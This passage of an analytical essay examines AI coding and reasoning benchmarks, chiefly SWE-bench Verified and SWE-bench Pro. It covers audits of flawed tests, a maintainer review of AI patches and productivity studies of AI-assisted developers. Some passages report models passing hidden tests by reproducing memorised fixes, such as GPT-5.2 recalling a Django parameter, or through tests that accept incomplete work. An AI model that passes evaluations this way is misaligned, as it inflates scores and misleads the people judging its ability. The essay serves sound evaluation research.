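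Even if Astra practised on similar games, its gain may be real, since practising may be how a model learns to explore. Witness results for Astra would help show how far the skill transfers, as would results on a new set of games with a different kind of screen and controls. If Astra's lead over older models shrank there to what the ECI predicts, the rest of its lead on ARC-AGI-3 would probably have come from training on this format. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for every public game to find where they went wrong. Running the same kind of analysis on each model in the series could show whether newer models discover the rules sooner or mostly make fewer mistakes once they know them.

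Google's Gemini 4 Argon offers another check. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on a broad index, the same as Astra, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 30. If ARC-AGI-3 scores simply rise steeply with general ability, Argon should score near 60% in the Standard harness. A score of 10% or 20% would suggest that Astra has a skill, or has had a kind of practice, that the index doesn't capture.

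## SWE-bench Verified and software work outside the test

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to check against anything outside the test, because nobody is paid to play its games. SWE-bench Verified scores are easier to check, because the test uses problems from real software projects. Researchers have separately asked the people who run such projects to judge agents' work, and have measured how much more software programmers produce when they use AI.

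### From a bug report to a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept requests that had been merged into the project's code, resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and kept the request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects.

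The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and has to write its own fix, called a patch, without seeing the tests. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test that the human fix made pass, as well as every test that checks whether the rest of the program still works (a median of 51 per issue).

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contrasts a good task with a bad one. In the good task, a function in a mathematics library crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that it returns the right expression after the fix. In the bad one, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words that the project's maintainers chose in a discussion the agent can't read.

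OpenAI hired 93 developers to find flawed tasks in SWE-bench. They reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each, and OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of them reported a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest. Most are small jobs, and the reviewers thought that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

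### From 1.96% to 95%

The best-known starting point is Claude 2's score of 1.96% in October 2023. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and Claude 2 had to write a patch without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%.

| Date | System | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
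| October 2023 | Claude 2 with file search | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in the Agentless harness | Original | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in the Agentless harness | Verified | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of code | Verified | 65% |
| About August 2025 | Best score | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best score | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |
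| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95% |

The second and third rows describe the same model in the same harness, so the change of tasks alone doubled its score. The score rose partly because the tasks were easier. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if it had removed many impossible tasks.

Harnesses made even larger differences in the early years. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early file-search harness and 28.3% with one called CodeR. Scores from the same tester aren't always comparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade of its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 improved models' scores significantly. Its default chart then left out the older results. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each project so that agents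 can't look up the human fix.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% with Opus 4.6 to 93.9% with Mythos Preview in two months. A forum commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* called this "a huge discontinuous jump". On the logistic scale from the first section, with a ceiling of 100%, the same rise would have taken about 22 months at the pace of the preceding half-year, or nine months at the pace of the year before that. This puts Mythos Preview 7 to 20 months ahead of trend on this test, compared with four to five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The commenter also converted the scores to time horizons, which rose from 6 hours to 34, but warned that the result could be almost anything unless one knew the test's highest possible score.

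### The 138 problems that OpenAI checked

OpenAI tried to find out why progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed before Mythos Preview. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

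In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue hadn't requested. One human fix resolved three issues, but the agent saw only one of them and had to pass the tests for all three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

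The 59.4% figure applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems OpenAI examined, which were ones o3 often failed. A problem with an unfair test is much more likely than a sound one to be in that group, so the figure shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. Suppose that 50 of 500 problems are impossible and a model fails all of those plus a fifth of the sound ones. Impossible problems would make up 36% of its 140 failures but only 10% of the whole test.

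The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The unaudited problems probably have few tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 kept passing them, but some of their tests could accept wrong solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed, which now looks too low unless its reviewers applied a more lenient standard. MMLU has a smaller share of faulty questions, an estimated 6.49%.

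OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it had largely created the benchmark itself.

### Passing tests that nobody should pass

If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was just below that, so the plateau looked like saturation. Mythos Preview then failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the flawed ones. Fable 5 scored 95%, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), so it must have passed at least 57 of them.

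A model can sometimes pass such a test without having seen the answer, for example by guessing that a function will be called "get_annotation". It can also reproduce the answer from its training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

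OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to draw out any details they had memorized. All three could reproduce details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a login function after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of both the issue and the fix. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked some in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

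This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much that raised their scores. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models scored below 5%, so memorization could not have added much. Contamination probably matters more at high scores, where many of the remaining tasks need information that the issue leaves out.

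According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to look for memorised solutions and concluded that contamination didn't explain Mythos Preview's gain. Results on a newer test give that conclusion some support.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI had questioned models to check for contamination and found less of it in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

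Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. On the logistic scale, this gain is nearly as large as the one on Verified, so Mythos Preview is unlikely to have merely memorised more of Verified. But the baseline is very different on SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have taken about three and a half months. It took two, so Mythos Preview was only about a month and a half ahead of that pace.

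Mythos Preview was 7 to 20 months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified but less than two months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, which is closer to the lead of one to two months on the industry-wide index. Both SWE-bench estimates are rough. Early agents on Pro may have used weak harnesses, and if so, the models improved more slowly than the scores suggest and Mythos Preview's lead was larger. On Verified, flawed tests probably held scores down for months and made the trend look too flat, which would make the lead look too large.

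In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and AI agents and human engineers then examined these separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole public set is broken, whereas the 59.4% for Verified is not a share of a whole set. The true figure could be higher if the filter missed some broken tasks.

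Some of the flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers found that tests for 9.4% of the tasks covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3%, which means the model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, it still passed at least 105 of the rejected tasks. Subtracting the broken tasks therefore doesn't give the highest possible score on a test like this.

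### What maintainers would merge

Passing the tests is only part of what a project requires of a patch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would any other contribution, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

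The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. The maintainers were more lenient than usual in one respect, since they did not require patches to include tests.

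METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether progress on the benchmark is real. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR used only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A benchmark can overstate every agent's ability and still track improvement fairly well. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the study also doesn't show whether maintainers would accept many more patches from Mythos Preview or Fable 5.

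METR's results do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, though they seem to at first. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and for only one issue did they find a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Some of the failed patches must also have come from weaker models that got a fair problem wrong, whereas OpenAI chose problems on which a reasonably strong model often failed.

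### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

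Not all of this increase was due to AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. If everyone had begun splitting their work into smaller requests, for example, the subtraction would remove that effect. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they started and the rest as they used the tools more. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level.

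He and colleagues found little sign that people were raising the count without doing more work, as they may when a count becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. They caution that these figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study, and many programmers regarded them as a step change. The researchers looked for a jump in output after each release, and also after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. They found as large a jump after the invented release as after the real ones. AI use was climbing so steeply throughout the company that the data can't show whether a better model caused a jump.

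Because of the extra code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per review. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but some defects take a long time to appear.

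### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

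| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for people's time. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

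y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the code coming in and h is the human effort available to review and finish it, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do their part.

The gains shrink again once software reaches the public. More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where finding users is less of an obstacle.

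### Why the scores and the output differ

The gap between a score of 95% and a 30% rise in releases could mean that the test overstates agents' skill, that real tasks require more than the test does, or that agents write good code but other steps limit output. More than one of these explanations could be true, and testing each one requires different evidence.

If the test overstated skill, agents would do worse on new problems of the same kind. Memorised fixes and tests that accept incomplete solutions both suggest that it does overstate skill, as do patches that passed the tests but that maintainers thought didn't solve the problem. This explanation matters most for the last 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to pass dozens of tests that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair.

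Real software tasks clearly demand more than SWE-bench Verified does. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and someone had already described the problem and decided it was worth fixing. Agents failed review partly on standards that the tests never checked. If these extra demands explained the whole gap, feedback and clearer instructions should close much of it. This explanation also fits METR's 2025 study, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI even though models at the time already solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

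Delays in review and release would remain even if an agent wrote perfect code, so the small rise in releases is weak evidence against the benchmark. The doubling of pull requests doesn't validate the benchmark either, because people chose the tasks, guided the agents and corrected the results. The existing studies cover different models, projects and years, so they can't show exactly how much each of the three causes contributes to the gap.

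SWE-bench Verified has had more outside scrutiny than most benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread gaps in construct validity. It calls for more explicit validation and offers eight recommendations and a checklist for people who design benchmarks or interpret their results. SWE-bench Verified looks like a test of software engineering, and models that improve on it also improve on SWE-bench Pro. It predicts performance in real settings less well, because passing the tests has turned out to be quite different from getting a patch accepted.

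Researchers can also measure the work directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated its own development. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, run randomised trials that compare people with AI, and look back at how often errors escaped human review. Anthropic's index of automated research measures some of this, but relies on Claude to rate the work.
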